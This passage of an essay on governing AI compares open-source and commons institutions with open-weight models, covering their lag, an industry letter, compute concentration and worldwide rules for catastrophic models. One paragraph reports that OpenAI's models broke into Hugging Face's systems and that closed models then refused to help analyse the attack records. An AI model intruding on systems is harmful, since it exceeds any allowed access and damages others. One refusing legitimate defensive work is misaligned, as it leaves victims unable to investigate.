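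Valencia's farmers can't copy their river, so a court has to settle some of the disputes that Debian's developers can settle by leaving with a copy of the software. It helps that the farmers have known one another for years and will need the same canals next season. These explanations come from a few well-known institutions that survived, though, and many forgotten projects probably had good rules too. Software mistakes are also unusually easy to fix. A bad Debian release annoys its users until somebody repairs it, but a bad decision about a dangerous virus can't be undone.

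### Models that anyone can copy

Like Debian, open-weight models let people leave and take a copy with them. If a company changes a closed model or cuts off a customer, the customer can only look for another supplier. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it whatever the company decides.

These models are a few months behind the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) takes an open model's score on a combined index and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, and Kimi's was only 64 days when its weights came out in November. In May, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends,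 used a different index and found that the lag had averaged four months since the start of the year.

The true gap may be wider. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones, whose questions developers haven't seen. It estimated that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Kimi, it would be about six months behind. The analysis notes that some private testers may run open models through outside services that worsen their performance, which would exaggerate the gap. However, no public index can include models that companies keep private.

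On 24 July 2026 American companies published an open letter asking the government not to restrict open-weight models prematurely. The letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), argues that such models spread the gains from AI, free customers from dependence on one supplier and let outsiders find faults. Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta were among the first to sign. OpenAI and Anthropic were initially missing (Fortune, 2026), but OpenAI and Google joined over the following weekend (Axios, *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, 2026). By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed, but Anthropic had not. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, objects that a developer can't revoke or update weights after publishing them.

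A company's business helps predict its view, as Axios points out. Nvidia sells more chips when more people run models, while Anthropic sells access to models that only it has. Google and OpenAI are exceptions, since they signed the letter although they also mostly sell closed models. These commercial interests don't make either side's argument wrong. The signatories concede Amodei's point that developers can't control weights once they are released.

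An incident that same month supported the signatories' position. OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the records of the attack, commercial closed models refused on security grounds, so it used open models that it could run itself. The suppliers of the closed models had in effect decided whether a victim could investigate, although presumably they only meant to avoid helping hackers.

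People who download published weights still need computers to run them. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 1,100 gigabytes, so storing them in memory would require 35 home graphics cards with 32 gigabytes each. Compressing every parameter to half a byte would still require 18 cards. Most people will therefore rent computers from a cloud company or use a much smaller model.

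Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. If everybody had the same model, these five could run nearly two and a half times as many copies as the rest of the world together. All but Oracle signed the letter calling for AI's gains to be "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands", and these four own most of the hardware. The five companies are rivals, and Epoch AI estimates that most AI computing power probably doesn't go to frontier AI. But in an emergency the companies, or a government that commanded them, could use it differently.

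People who use an open-weight model can adapt it and keep it forever, but they depend on someone rich to publish its successor, because training one takes far more computing power than most users could pay for. Even OpenAI and Anthropic depend almost entirely on the large cloud companies for computing power, according to Epoch AI. Meta had published the weights of its Llama models, but in April 2026 it released Muse Spark without publishing its weights. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay by an AI safety researcher, accepts that AI becomes more capable with ever larger data centres, but denies that people must therefore accept a monopoly on intelligence.

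Open weights make it harder for one company to cut off people's access or to hide how its current model behaves. They do less to stop someone who has the most chips and an unreleased model.

### The town downstream

A published model can also harm people who never wanted anyone to have it, and self-government by its users does not protect them. In 1972 the socialist writer Jeremy Brecher raised the general problem with Bookchin, asking what would stop a self-governing Troy, New York, from dumping untreated sewage into the Hudson River, which supplies drinking water to towns downstream.

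Bookchin replied that people in an ecological and democratic society wouldn't do something so irresponsible. Simpson thinks nobody can entirely avoid relying on good character, but Bookchin relies on it far too much. Suppose treatment would cost Troy $2 million a year and save the towns downstream $10 million. Even decent residents might persuade themselves that the river dilutes everything, since they would save the money and other people would fall ill. Bookchin also accepted that a confederation's majority could stop a member from violating human rights or ruining the environment. That is a better answer, but it lets the majority give orders to a town that disagrees.

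Ostrom's principles don't solve the problem either, because they explain how a group with clear boundaries can look after something its members share, not how it should treat outsiders. A price-fixing cartel could have clear membership, rules its members chose, careful monitoring and rising fines, and last for a very long time at its customers' expense.

Federalists answer that the body making a decision should include everyone the decision seriously affects, and should decide only that matter. Troy would run its own schools, but a river authority would set the limit on sewage. Voting alone does not protect the minority in such a body. If nine of ten towns are upstream, they can outvote the tenth and go on dumping, so the tenth town also needs a right to clean water and a court that can enforce it. James Madison defended the American constitution partly on these grounds. He wanted power divided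 between levels of government, and between branches within each level, so that ambitious officials would restrain one another.

The Hudson's history gives some support to both sides. A higher authority helps the town downstream only if it takes the town's side. In the year of Brecher's challenge, Congress passed the Clean Water Act, which required cities to treat their sewage and paid for most of the new plants. The river became much cleaner. But General Electric discharged toxic chemicals called PCBs into the upper Hudson for about thirty years, until 1977, and for most of that time neither the state nor the federal government stopped it.

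Dangerous AI may threaten everyone in the world, wherever it is built. Ostrom argued late in her life that cities, regions and countries should cut carbon emissions in parallel instead of waiting for a global treaty. That works for emissions because every cut helps. If each of 30 countries had a 95 percent chance of keeping its promise, the world could expect about 95 percent of the planned reduction. If they had promised instead to stop anyone from publishing a model that could design a deadly virus, a single failure would make the model available everywhere. The chance that all 30 succeeded, each independently with the same probability, would be only 21 percent.

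The federalist reply therefore leads to a worldwide rule for the few models whose release could cause a catastrophe, with everything else left to smaller bodies. The rule need not come from one world authority, since several national inspectorates could check one another's work. But someone would need the power to stop a country or company that refused to comply, and an anarchist can fairly object that this is a central authority over one subject. However, a refusal would also endanger people who never agreed to the risk.
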